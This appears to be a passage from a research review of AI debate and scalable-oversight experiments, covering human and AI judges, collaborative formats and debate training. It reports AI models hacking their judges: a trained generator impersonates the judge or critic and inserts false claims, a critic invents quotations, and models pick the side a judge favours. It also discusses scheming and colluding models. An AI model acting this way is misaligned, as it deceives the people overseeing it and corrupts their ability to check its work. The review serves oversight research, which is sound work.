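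In the consultancy group, 18 of the 41 judges who started with the right answer abandoned it, and 16 of the 39 who started with a wrong answer corrected it. These rates are nearly the same, as one would expect if judges followed a consultant who was right half the time. Consultancy did not make the judges more accurate, but it raised their average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100. After debate, average confidence rose less, from 58 to 68.

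The samples are too small for a precise estimate of the difference in accuracy between the two formats. Final answers were correct in 53 of 92 cases after debate and 39 of 80 after consultancy. By a rough calculation, these results are compatible with anything from a 6-point disadvantage for debate to a 24-point advantage. The pattern of changed answers is better evidence that debate had an effect that consultancy didn't.

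Erroneous judges, who began with the false general belief, improved most. Their accuracy rose from 20 to 44 percent, so they were still wrong slightly more often than right after the debate. Grounded judges' accuracy rose from 62 to 70 percent. Neither change was statistically significant on its own after correction for the number of tests.

Another 89 people read a debate about one claim and then answered a question about a different claim on the same topic. They were right 58.4 percent of the time, which wasn't significantly better than guessing. Carro and colleagues take the similar figures as a sign that what people learn from a debate carries over to related questions. They may be right, but an experiment this size could easily have missed a difference of ten points between the two formats, so finding no difference is weak evidence that there is none.

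### Panels and weighted votes

Carro and colleagues tested several versions of a jury in place of a single judge. In one, people read the debate, gave their verdicts, and then discussed the case in an online chat for three to ten minutes. Accuracy barely changed, from 63.0 percent before the discussion to 62.2 percent after it, though people became more confident. In another version, each person talked to two AI models instructed to defend opposite answers. Accuracy rose from 54.3 to 57.1 percent during that discussion, an increase well within what chance could produce.

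Voting looked more successful. The researchers sorted judges who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three, whose members never met, and worked out how each group would have voted. A simple majority would have been right in 43.1 percent of the groups before the debate and in 62.5 percent afterwards.

This 19-point gain is larger than the gain for individual judges, mostly because of the arithmetic of majority voting. Voting lowers accuracy when each judge is right less than half the time. Three independent judges who are each right 45 percent of the time produce a correct majority 42.5 percent of the time. If each is right 60 percent of the time, the majority is correct 64.8 percent of the time. A 15-point improvement in the judges therefore becomes a 22-point improvement in the vote, although voting itself adds less than five points to the final accuracy.

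In a weighted vote, each judge's vote counts in proportion to their confidence. If two judges choose the false statement with confidence 40 and 45 and a third chooses the true one with confidence 95, the third judge wins by 95 to 85. This rule produced the highest accuracy in the human experiments, 65.3 percent after the debate, up from 45.8 percent before it. The gain was the same as with a simple majority, because weighting added a net two correct groups out of 72 both before and after the debate.

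Judges' confidence after a debate does seem to help predict whether their verdicts are correct. When the researchers pooled the judges who had read a debate and kept only verdicts with a confidence of at least 75, accuracy rose from 61 to 74 percent. An overseer could therefore accept confident verdicts and send the rest to someone else. However, raising the threshold to 85 left only 28 percent of the verdicts, and their accuracy was still only 75 percent.

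### AI models as judges

Human judgement is expensive, so anyone who used debate at scale would probably want AI models to do most of the judging. Carro and colleagues repeated their experiment with a range of models as judges, all weaker than the debater on standard benchmarks and none the latest available when the paper appeared. They first let the models judge without instructions about what to believe. They then added a general belief to each model's instructions, true in half the cases and false in the other half, to imitate the balanced human sample. The table gives percentage accuracy before and after debate, with asterisks marking statistically significant changes.

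| Judge | No belief supplied | Belief supplied |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9 → 90.4* | 51.5 → 52.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 → 96.0 | 52.5 → 53.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 → 91.3 | 50.3 → 60.1* |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 → 84.9 | 53.8 → 60.9* |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 → 79.0 | 52.3 → 50.8 |

Three much smaller models all became less accurate after reading the debate when they were not given a belief. Gemma 3 4B fell the most, from 72.3 to 47.5 percent, which is no better than guessing.

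The averages don't show that the effects of debate and consultancy on Claude Sonnet 4 depended on whether the belief supplied in its instructions was true. After debate, its accuracy rose slightly with a true belief and fell slightly with a false one. After consultancy, its accuracy fell from 92 to 75 percent with a true belief and rose from 11 to 21 percent with a false one. A lone consultant could talk the model out of its position, but two debaters gave it arguments for whichever position it had. Gemini 2.5 Pro, by contrast, became more accurate after debate when given a false belief, going from 3.5 to 20.2 percent.

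It's doubtful whether this measures the same thing as the human experiment. The model was instructed to answer from an assigned point of view but to change its mind if the debate gave it strong enough reasons. A model that kept a false belief may have been playing its part, whereas the people actually held their beliefs. The results without a supplied belief are easier to interpret, but in those tests the models mostly knew the answers already.

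The paper's title, which contrasts people who correct themselves with AI models that don't, should be read with care. People improved more, but the five models in the table still ended far ahead, at 79 to 96 percent against 58 percent for people. For these questions, an overseer who wanted correct verdicts should have used an AI judge, and would often have done about as well without a debate. The models' advantage came from facts that were probably in their training data. It wouldn't help with questions whose answers aren't in any training data, which include many of the questions that oversight is for.

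Carro and colleagues tentatively suggest that debate works best when the judge is weaker than the debaters, but not too weak. Claude Sonnet 4 may have been too close to the debater in ability to need its help, and Gemma 3 4B too far below it to follow its arguments. The human judges fit this explanation less well, because they presumably knew the least about these topics and still benefited. Perhaps a person can follow an argument about an unfamiliar subject better than a very small model can. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) found a simpler pattern in debates about common misconceptions, where judges with greater general capability did better, while the debaters' success rate stayed flat.

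Rahman and colleagues got more favourable results from AI judges. On the COVID-19 claims, GPT-4o and the small Qwen2.5-7B were right about 70 percent of the time after a debate, as were the human judges. GPT-4o was right 78.5 percent of the time when the researchers gave it the demographic details and beliefs of their human participants. Every kind of judge was more accurate after debate than after consultancy. But the debaters had sources that the judges lacked, which is the condition under which debate had worked before.

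GPT-4o and the human judges were equally accurate, but they shared only some of their errors and made many different ones. They gave the same verdict on 68 percent of the debates. Two judges who were each right 70 percent of the time and made unrelated mistakes would agree on 58 percent. An argument that fools one kind of judge may well fail on the other, so researchers who use AI judges as cheap substitutes for people should expect to miss some of the mistakes people make.

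AI panels had more trouble than human ones. Carro and colleagues had panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discuss the debate, with two copies starting from one belief and the third from the other. A copy in the minority was about three times as likely to change its answer as one in the majority. Minority copies that started with the true belief changed their answer more often than those that started with the false one. When the panel had to reach a unanimous verdict, accuracy fell from 49 to 44 percent, mostly because panels that began with a correct majority abandoned the right answer during discussion.

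Seven copies of a model did no better than three, as one would expect if copies share the same weaknesses. Mixed panels of seven, drawn from different models, improved from 58 to 64 percent during discussion. The researchers also gave these panelists different personal backgrounds, so either kind of variety could explain the improvement.

### Debaters who argue badly for falsehoods

All these experiments need a debater that can make a good case for a wrong answer, and AI models, which are trained to be truthful, often can't. A group at New York University planned to test debate across a real gap in expertise by having models debate computer code before judges who couldn't program. According to *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem*, the group dropped the project because GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus argued too poorly for wrong answers to easy questions and made too many mistakes on both sides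 of harder ones.

Human devil's advocates do less well than sincere dissenters, and *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports a parallel result for debates on subjective questions, as judged by an AI model. If a debater argues less well against what it believes, and its beliefs are mostly true, the honest side wins more often than it would against a capable liar. Part of the judges' accuracy after a debate may come from this handicap. The comparison between debate and consultancy is less affected, because a consultant arguing for a false answer has the same difficulty.

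Carro and colleagues worried that their truthful debaters would end up arguing the same position in different words, so they made each one stick to its general statement. This kept the sides apart but probably made the false side easier to beat. In the debate about supersonic flight, the honest debater pointed out that the Concorde was carrying passengers from 1976. Its opponent, which had to maintain that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft, replied that "you cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist". A debater free to change its position could have admitted that the Concorde flew and argued only about American policy. That would have been a reasonable case, since the United States funded the development of a supersonic airliner until 1971. No expert in the field had checked the statements.

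The researchers also chose which falsehoods the debaters had to defend. An AI system that wanted to deceive its judge could instead pick the false claim that the judge was least able to reject, as in the prime-counting example. Average accuracy over a fixed list of claims shows little about how well a judge would do against such a system. Training on the judge's verdicts could teach debaters to find such claims, and Kenton, Janzer and colleagues expect that debaters trained this way will learn to exploit the judge unless something restrains them.

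## Experiments that let AI debaters agree, concede or choose a side

A debater with an assigned side has to attack a right answer as hard as a wrong one. Several recent studies drop that rule and let a debater concede, a critic agree with the answer it is checking, or an advocate choose which answer to defend. Because these studies don't require anyone to disagree, they come closer than earlier experiments to showing whether a judge needs debaters who must oppose each other or only someone who is free to object.

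### Two models that try to settle their disagreement

Jiang, Chen and colleagues made the most direct comparison in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*. They had pairs of AI models answer difficult multiple-choice questions separately, then kept the 620 questions on which exactly one model in the pair was right. The pairs were GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking. The judge, GPT-4o mini or Gemma 3 4B, was much weaker and got only about 20 percent of these questions right without help.

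The collaborative format works as follows:

1. Each model reads the other's answer and reasoning.
2. It lists every point on which they conflict and says who has the stronger argument on each. The aim is to find the crux, the disputed premise or step that the disagreement turns on.
3. It keeps its own answer or adopts the other's, explains its reasoning again, and reports low, medium or high confidence.
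4. If the two models now agree, the discussion ends. Otherwise they repeat these steps, for up to five rounds.
5. The judge reads their final positions and decides.

In the debate format, each model had to defend its first answer for all five rounds. One question asked for the intermediate result needed to make 24 from the numbers 3, 3, 7 and 7, using each exactly once. Claude chose 3/7, because (3 + 3/7) × 7 = 24. GPT-4o chose 6, but the only way it gave to reach 24 was 3 × 7 + 3, which leaves out one of the sevens. It kept recommending 6 as the simpler choice until the end, even after admitting that Claude's solution was valid. The judge wasn't persuaded, but it learned nothing useful from those speeches.

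Judges were right 62.1 percent of the time after a collaborative discussion, 49.2 percent after a debate, and 57.0 percent when the two models argued for their answers separately, without seeing each other's arguments. Debate did worse than separate arguments and no better than tossing a coin between the two proposed answers, so it was a weak baseline to compare collaborative discussion against.

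The stronger model in each pair gave a correct first answer 64.6 percent of the time on average, so an overseer who knew which model was stronger could have done slightly better by skipping the discussion and using that answer. Results differed a lot between the two pairs. Judges were right 67.6 percent of the time with GLM and Kimi, compared with 64.9 percent for Kimi alone, but only 56.5 percent of the time with GPT-4o and Claude, compared with 64.4 percent for Claude alone.

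Collaboration might have helped only because the stronger model persuaded the weaker one. To check this, Jiang and colleagues removed questions at random until each model was right about half the time. Collaboration still beat debate in 11 of 12 settings. Averaging their results gives collaboration an accuracy of about 54 percent for the first pair of models and 64 percent for the second, compared with about 50 percent for trusting either model's first answer. This is the study's best evidence that discussion can move two models towards the truth, though the evidence is much stronger for the second pair.

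The published figures also show how often each model switched to the other's answer in a given round.

| Model | Switched when its answer was right | Switched when its answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 49% |
| GLM-4.6 | 59% | 69% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 27% | 48% |

If discussion reliably exposed mistakes, models would switch answers much more often when they were wrong than when they were right. Only Kimi's two rates differ widely. GPT-4o gave up its answer nearly every time, whether or not it was right. On the hardest set of questions, Claude's first answer was right 64 percent of the time, but after Claude talked to GPT-4o, the judges were right only about 38 percent of the time. Letting Claude concede did a lot of harm there, because it abandoned right answers.

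### How agreement moves trust from the judge to the debaters

The two models ended in agreement at least 96 percent of the time on every set of questions. The judge's instructions stated whether the models agreed and allowed it to override an agreement it found unreliable. As judge, GPT-4o mini overrode the agreement in 2 of 607 cases.

Jiang and colleagues give a formula for the judge's accuracy that shows what follows from this. Let T be the share of questions on which the models agree on the right answer, D the share on which they still disagree at the end, and q the probability that the judge picks the right side of a remaining disagreement. If the judge accepts every agreed answer, then

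accuracy = T + qD.

On the remaining questions, both models settle on the wrong answer. The paper calls this an agreement trap, and the judge gets all of these questions wrong.

Suppose that out of 100 questions, the models agree on the right answer to 60, agree on the wrong answer to 36, and disagree about 4. A judge who tosses a coin for the last 4 gets 62 right, and a perfect judge gets 64. In a debate the models never agree, so T is zero, D is one, and accuracy is q. The coin-tossing judge then gets 50 right and the perfect judge gets all 100. If the models were worse at discussion and agreed on the right answer to only 45 questions, even a perfect judge would get at most 49.

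With collaboration, the result therefore depends less on the judge's skill. With these numbers, debate is better for any judge who can pick the right side more than 62.5 percent of the time. This fits the earlier finding that collaboration helped the weakest judge and slightly hurt stronger ones. It also explains why GPT-4o mini and Gemma differed by 14 points after debates on one set of science questions but by less than 2 after collaboration, when the debaters had already made nearly all the decisions.

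The paper also proves that collaboration beats debate when the judge is weak enough and the models' confidence is accurate enough. The proof guarantees agreement on the right answer with probability at least 1 − 8β, where β is the worse of the two models' Brier scores, the measure of confidence used in the COVID-19 study. This bound exceeds one half only if β is below 1/16. But the experiment counted "high" confidence as a probability of 0.75, so even a model that was always right and always highly confident would score exactly 1/16. The theorem therefore can't explain the results, so the case for collaboration has to rest on the experiments.

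These experiments assume that the models follow instructions and reason in good faith. If a model is dishonest, collaboration seems more vulnerable than debate, although Jiang and colleagues say the two are similarly vulnerable. A dishonest collaborator only has to convince its partner, and then nobody is left to object, whereas in a debate the opponent has to keep objecting and the judge sees both cases. In Nemeth's experiments, part of the value of dissent came from breaking unanimity, but collaboration produces unanimity before the judge is involved. Telling the models to be more agreeable or more resistant changed accuracy by less than two points on the one set of questions where the researchers tried it.

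### Leaving the disagreement in the transcript

Models can cooperate without having to agree. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways for two models to discuss whether another AI's answer contained a mistake. In the competitive format, each model defended an assigned verdict. In the consensus-seeking format, they revised their views towards agreement. In the collaborative format, each was supposed to add evidence the other had missed, accept its correct points and say where its own claims might be wrong. A program checked that quotations were exact, and the judge saw any remaining disagreement.

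The study scored each format with F2, a measure that penalises missed errors more than false alarms. If P is the share of alarms that are genuine and R is the share of errors found, then

F2 = 5PR / (4P + R).

A format that finds 80 percent of the errors scores 0.71 even if only half of the errors it reports are real, while a format that finds half of the errors scores 0.54 even if 80 percent of the errors it reports are real.

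Over ten runs with each of four model pairings, the collaborative format scored 12 to 37 points higher than the competitive one, but only 0.6 to 2.6 points higher than the consensus-seeking one. Compared with the better of the two models working alone, it scored 2.1 to 2.6 points higher in three pairings and 1.5 points lower in the fourth, where GPT-4o mini was paired with a much weaker model. Adding a second model therefore helped very little, even when the two collaborated.

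Chen and colleagues found that consensus-seeking models resolved their disagreements largely without regard to which model was right. A strong model would drop a correct verdict to agree with a weaker model, and the pair then scored close to the average of their individual scores. The competitive models instead misstated the task's requirements and overstated their certainty.

The paper also offers a proof that collaboration is at least as good as consensus-seeking, which is at least as good as competition. Competition by itself guarantees no improvement, because debaters have no reason to be informative if the judge ignores them, and the judge is right to ignore them if they say nothing informative. But the proof compares the worst outcome that competition could settle into with the best outcome for the other formats. It also defines collaborators as agents who want to inform the judge,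 so much of the ranking comes from the definitions. Instructing a model to be informative doesn't give it that aim.

This experiment also didn't test whether a weaker model can oversee a stronger one, because the judge was the same model as the first debater. It shows that two models can combine their information slightly better when neither has to win, which is useful but is a different problem from oversight.

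### A critic who may agree

Elasky and colleagues did use weaker judges. In their experiments on programming problems and visual puzzles, the critic could agree with the answer and was not told to object. The baseline was open consultancy, which has no critic.

They measured judges by macro-F1, which scores a judge separately on right and wrong answers and averages the two scores. Accuracy can overstate the skill of a judge who approves every answer. If 61 percent of the answers are right, such a judge is 61 percent accurate but has a macro-F1 of only 0.38.

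The critic helped in three of the five pairings, raising macro-F1 by 14 to 16 points. One of these gains fell from 14 points to 7 when the researchers simplified the judge's instructions. In those three pairings, judges approved wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often, without rejecting many more right ones.

Judges needed the critic's check on the answer, but the rebuttals that followed added nothing measurable. When the judge saw only the answer and the critic's first comment, it gave the same verdict as after a full debate in 94 to 99 percent of cases. A second consultant wasn't a substitute for the critic. On programming problems, the researchers replaced the critic with another consultant who worked independently. This made no significant difference in one pairing and lowered the judge's score by nearly 6 points in another.

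The May paper attributes the split to whether the critic is a better classifier than the unaided judge and whether the judge checks the critic's claims. In all five pairings, these conditions were either both met or both unmet, so the results can't show which matters more. The successful pairings also used the most capable models, so both conditions may only reflect model capability.

In June, the same researchers rewrote the accompanying post, *When does debate help a weak judge*, and added mathematics problems. In the new version, they emphasize the judge more and say that debate helps once the judge's ability exceeds a threshold that varies by subject. The table gives macro-F1 for all eight combinations of subject and models.

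| Subject | Debater / judge | Answer only | Answer and critic's first comment | Full consultancy | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.66 | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
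| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.58 |

The post counts five of these eight combinations as successes for debate over consultancy. One of the five is gpt-oss on mathematics, where debate scored 0.75 and consultancy 0.68. But that judge also scored 0.75 when it saw only the answer. The consultant's speeches had misled the judge, and the critic only brought the score back to that level. Debate clearly improves on showing the judge only the answer in just four combinations.

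The evidence for a threshold is also weak. On code, the three judges could solve 65, 59 and 52 percent of the problems on their own, and only the strongest benefited from a critic. A threshold between 59 and 65 percent fits this, but with only three results, many other explanations would fit too. If there is a threshold, it creates a trade-off, because a more capable judge is better at checking the critic but has less to learn from it.

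The post gives a less favourable account of the judges than the paper did. The Qwen3.5-35B judge's recall (roughly, the share of answers it labelled correctly) was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. The authors conclude that the judge was probably rubber-stamping the critic's opinion. Yet the paper had classed this judge as careful, reporting that it checked the answer for itself at least 97 percent of the time after hearing a critic. The two findings are compatible because the paper's figure covers only correct verdicts, which leaves out the cases where the critic misled the judge. Some of the drop in recall is probably also due to hard questions, on which critics make more mistakes.

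In the successful pairings, judges who heard the critic scored within 3 points of the critic's own score. A judge who does about as well as the critic and usually makes the same mistakes adds little, so here too the verdict depends mostly on the stronger model's honesty. The critic was also a copy of the model whose answer it checked. If that model deliberately gave a wrong answer, the critic could agree with it.

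One reader of the post objected that macro-F1 might favour debate and that the format was just "a scaffolded grader", a more elaborate way to mark answers. The choice of metric turned out not to matter much, because plain accuracy also rose by 8 to 11 points in the three pairings the paper had counted as successes, although on mathematics the larger Qwen pairing gained only 2.5 points.

The second objection describes the experiment accurately. These critics had no assigned side and no reward for winning, so the result is evidence that objections help, but not that a contest does. A planned later version would add rewards. It would give no reward when the critic agrees with the answer, but would penalise both models if that answer is wrong. This would discourage false agreement, provided somebody knows the right answer.

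### Choosing which answer to defend

An advocate can also choose its side before it argues. In *Open consultancy*, Roger (2024) considers AI systems that may be scheming, meaning they hide their real aims from the people overseeing them. Roger argues that letting even such a system pick the answer it argues for can work, as long as developers train it to make its answers and justifications as convincing as possible.

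In the earlier example, a judge believes a truthful model with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6. If the experimenters assign the answer at random, and the judge chooses the other answer when unconvinced, the judge is right 60 percent of the time. A consultant that chooses its own answer and aims only to convince the judge will choose the true answer every time, which raises the judge's accuracy to 80 percent. The consultant's hidden aims don't matter if training has made it act only to convince the judge. The consultant that Kenton, Siegel and colleagues used hadn't been through such training, so their result doesn't test this argument.

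Akbir Khan, who led the 2024 experiments with more persuasive debaters, doubts that truth has this advantage when the judge hears only one side. He says he could write a plausible argument that the square root of 3 is rational and another that it is irrational, and that a judge who saw either alone would accept it. In the example, if both answers convinced the judge with probability 0.9, the consultant would gain nothing by choosing the true one. In a debate, the judge can compare the two arguments, so an opponent helps whatever their motive.

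*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* tested which side AI models choose when trying to persuade a judge. It used 145 moral dilemmas and other questions of opinion. The researchers established which answer each of four models usually gave, and kept only questions where rewording didn't change that answer. They then described a judge who would probably hold the opposite view and asked the model to choose a side to defend. For example, a model that put duty above revenge might be told that the judge was a vindictive person who favoured vigilante justice.

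The models often switched from their own views to the side that the judge seemed likely to prefer, but they seldom switched when they were told nothing about the judge. Expecting an opponent had no consistent effect, since two of the models switched more often when they expected to argue alone and the other two when they expected a debate. These questions have no correct answers, so the study can't show how often such choices would mislead a judge. But it suggests that if an AI advocate chooses the most convincing side, it may choose the one that suits the judge's prejudices, and training it to be more convincing could make this worse.

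When these models argued, an AI judge with no assigned character believed them more often if they were defending their own opinions. But another AI model that compared single arguments rated the ones they had made against their own opinions as clearer and more relevant. The researchers suggest that arguing against a belief takes more effort and so produces more elaborate arguments.

A simpler possibility is that the judge shared most of the debaters' opinions. It probably had opinions of its own, since it chose the same side of a given question 78 to 86 percent of the time, whoever argued for it. Shared opinions would make the debaters win more often when arguing for what they believed, even if they argued no better. They would also weaken the study as evidence that models find it harder to argue for what they think is false.

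## Experiments that train models in opposing roles

In almost all the AI experiments so far, a prompt gave each model its role, and there was no penalty for playing it badly. Training gives the model an incentive to play its role well. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, each attempt gets a score, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. If the score is a judge's verdict, the model learns whatever persuades that judge, including tricks nobody asked for.

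In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained debaters on reading-comprehension questions with two possible answers. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues point out that each debater had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. This kind of training can make debaters more persuasive and judges more accurate, but it can't show whether a model would choose better answers itself.

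### How one verdict pays both parties

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in August 2026 by letting the model choose its own answer. They trained a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge stayed the same and could solve about two thirds of the problems alone. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so for most of the experiment a weaker model was judging a stronger one.

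The generator and the critic were the same model with different prompts. The generator wrote a solution, the critic commented on it, and the judge decided whether the final answer was right. The judge voted eight times on each exchange. The reward was constant-sum, with the generator receiving the share of votes in its favor and the critic receiving the rest. If six of the eight votes went to the generator, it received 0.75 and the critic received 0.25.

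The researchers varied one party's text at a time to tell which solutions or critiques deserved the reward. On some problems the model wrote several solutions, each followed by one critique. On others it wrote one solution and several critiques, so a critique that received a higher reward than the others had probably done something useful, at least for the critic. The model learned from both kinds of comparison, so only about half of its training went into solving problems.

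This reward did not depend on the correct answers. The researchers used those answers to measure accuracy and to train a comparison model that they rewarded for being right. Another comparison model wrote solutions for the same judge without a critic.

In a post about the work, Kenton and colleagues compare the critic to a defence attorney who makes the strongest case regardless of guilt. They accept that the critic may lie, as long as the solutions improve, because users would never see the critic's output.

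### Better answers and a more reliable judge

At its peak, the model trained with a critic solved 74.7 percent of problems it hadn't trained on. The model trained without a critic solved 72.6 percent, and the model trained on correct answers solved 77.3 percent. Training with a critic therefore recovered about 45 percent of the accuracy lost by relying on the judge.

That is a gain of only two points. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.9 percent probability that debate had the higher peak, but they acknowledge that this figure is too high because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. The result is also less certain because they pooled four debate runs with different settings and compared them with three runs without a critic.

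The critic made a bigger difference after accuracy peaked. As training continued, accuracy levelled off with a critic but fell without one, even though the generator's reward kept rising. This difference matters more in practice because finding the peak requires the correct answers, which people who need the judge don't have.

The researchers measured the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a judge who is always right and 0 for one whose verdicts have nothing to do with the truth. Let TP and TN be the numbers of correct approvals and correct rejections, and FP and FN the numbers of wrong approvals and wrong rejections. Then

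MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are right, and the judge approves 60 of those and 10 of the wrong ones, which gives a coefficient of 0.52. If the generator then learns to persuade the judge to approve 68 right solutions and 25 wrong ones, its reward rises from 0.70 to 0.93 and the coefficient falls to 0.25. This is judge hacking, because the reward rises without the generator getting better at mathematics. In the experiment, the coefficient fell steadily without a critic and held up for much longer with one.

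Without a critic, the generator learned to write favourable reviews of its own solutions. By 30 percent of the way through training, about 90 percent of its solutions contained passages that impersonated the judge or a critic, and by 60 percent of the way, almost all did. The judge's own assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

In one of these problems, a boss gives a secretary nine letters in numbered order during the day. Each letter goes on top of a pile, and the secretary types from the top. Letter 8 was typed before lunch, and the task is to count the possible typing orders for after lunch. The generator counted 2^7 = 128, because each of the first seven letters is either still in the pile or not, and it treated letter 9 as always typed first after lunch. This left out the cases where letter 9 arrives later in the afternoon or has already been typed. If k of the first seven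 letters remain, there are k + 2 possibilities for letter 9, and the correct total is 704. The generator's solution also included the claim that "Bob can't find flaws", where Bob is the critic, although that run had no critic. The judge approved the answer.

The generator that faced a critic didn't show these behaviours late in training, though it still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed. Some of the critic's objections were very good. In one debate, the generator worked out a lower limit for a sum and assumed the sum could reach it. The critic, which was allowed 100 words, explained that at this value an equation that needed three positive solutions had only one real solution. The judge correctly ruled against the generator.

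The critic would probably help more if the judge were grading the reasoning. In these experiments the judge had to decide whether the final answer was right, and a solution with a bad step can still reach the right answer. A judge who agreed with the critic that a step was wrong might therefore still have to solve the problem from scratch.

### A critic told to be honest

The critic got one of two prompts. Under the "Honest Broker" prompt, its first duty was to the truth, and it was to confirm a correct solution. Under the "Incentive-Aligned" prompt, it was to give the strongest evidence against the solution. If it couldn't find a mistake, it was to avoid suggesting that the solution was right and instead direct the judge to the part most worth checking.

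By the end of training, both critics either pointed out steps that the generator had skipped or quibbled about the wording of the problem, such as whether it meant real or complex numbers. The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did later.

This is unsurprising given the reward. Suppose the solution is right and the judge would give it all eight votes if the critic agreed. A critic that agrees gets no reward, but one that wins a single vote by quibbling gets 0.125. Only one run used the second prompt, so the comparison is weak evidence, but it suggests that a reward for winning soon overrides an instruction to cooperate. The Honest Broker prompt asked for something like Stevens and Cohen's angelic devil's advocate, and training removed the cooperative attitude.

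### Why the critic needed a word limit

In preliminary runs without a length limit, the critiques grew longer and the critic soon won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to favour longer arguments. The generator's accuracy collapsed. If the judge rejects nearly everything, right and wrong solutions get about the same reward, and the generator has little to learn from.

Kenton and colleagues therefore limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and deducted reward in proportion to any excess. The critic could still reason privately at any length. Peak accuracy was similar under all three limits. At 150 words the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated, though the generator's accuracy did not fall. Even with the limits, the critic sometimes used capital letters and insisted that the judge reject a solution for what it called a catastrophic flaw.

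The researchers think that training with debate will probably lead to judge hacking unless something restrains the players. This is partly because the critic speaks second, so it can fit its attack to the solution, while the generator has to write something that holds up against any attack.

A word limit is a crude remedy, because explaining a subtle error may take more than 150 words. If the generator numbered its steps, the critic could in principle identify a bad one in a few words. The researchers tried numbered steps, but without a critic, and accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster than with ordinary solutions. Asking the judge to pick the better of two solutions was no substitute for criticism, because the generator hacked that judge faster than one shown a single solution.

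### Rebuttals and a weaker judge

Letting the generator reply to the critique made no difference in preliminary runs with the normal judge. The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its visible response to fewer than fifty words, so that it was unlikely to solve the problems itself. This judge stayed reliable longest when it saw both a critique and a rebuttal, followed by a critique alone, then neither. The generator's accuracy ranked the same way. With a rebuttal, the generator did nearly as well as it did under the normal judge with only a critique. Elasky and colleagues found no measurable benefit from rebuttals, but they hadn't trained their debaters.

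With the weakened judge, the critic invented quotations and falsely accused the generator of misreading the problem, and the generator's rebuttals were full of capital letters and accusations. Yet the judge seemed to focus more on the mathematics when it had a rebuttal to read. In one debate, a critic that had found no error told the judge to look carefully at the generator's use of calculus. The generator replied that the calculation was standard, and the judge correctly sided with the generator.

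The critic's progress stopped early in the main experiment, so the researchers checked whether it could do better if they rewarded it according to the correct answers. A critic trained to say whether a solution was right learned this reasonably well, but one rewarded for leading the judge to the right verdict improved only slowly. The trained model could evidently recognise many mistakes that it couldn't get the judge to accept, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were noisy or hard to change.

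### Models told to deceive the judge

In another set of runs, the generator's prompt asked for a convincing solution with a wrong final answer. At first the generator complied, sometimes clumsily, as when it wrote "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Later it ignored the prompt and solved the problems, and its accuracy peaked at about the same level as with the normal prompt. The reward was for convincing the judge, and a correct solution is usually the easiest to defend. The same recovery happened without a critic, so it is not a benefit of debate, although debate again kept the judge reliable for longer.

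A critic told to mislead the judge, by defending wrong solutions and attacking right ones, did not improve in the same way. The reward discourages such defenses but encourages such attacks, and with the weakened judge the critic kept inventing errors. This made the judge do worse, but the generator's accuracy rose about as much as it did with an ordinary critic.

The researchers say that a prompt is a mild test. A model that had learned to deceive during earlier training might not stop so easily. Kenton and colleagues add that debate gives an accurate signal only if both debaters are trying to win. Already misaligned models could collude to fool the judge.

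### Better answers from a deceived judge

Wells and colleagues had used a similar set-up, but their critic learned to fool the judge even as the answers improved. The generator can improve as long as right solutions are rewarded more than wrong ones. If the judge approves 10 percent of right solutions and 2 percent of wrong ones, it rejects 90 percent of the right solutions, but a right solution is still five times as likely to be approved as a wrong one. Such a judge can train the generator even though its verdicts are too unreliable to trust.

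Kenton and colleagues suspect that their results differ from those of Wells and colleagues because the tasks differed in difficulty. Wells and colleagues used an easier set of problems, most of which their Qwen model could already solve, and cut the model's reasoning short to leave it room to improve. Their judge was also nearly always right from the start. A critic that mostly sees correct solutions has few real errors to report, so it may have to invent some. Difficulty is probably only part of the explanation, because about three quarters of the solutions in the DeepMind experiment were also correct by the end. The word limits are another likely reason, since without them the DeepMind critic also came to dominate the game.

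### Picking the best argument instead of training for it

Gould and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment, a research organisation, studied similar incentives in 2026 without training any models. In their main experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each problem, 50 critiques of every solution and 20 rebuttals to every critique. A weaker judge then gave the probability that each solution was right. The researchers imitated a critic trained to win by taking the most damaging of several randomly drawn critiques, and a trained generator by taking the solution that the judge rated highest after such criticism. Each problem cost about $500, so they used only 28, divided between programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs in the language Lean.

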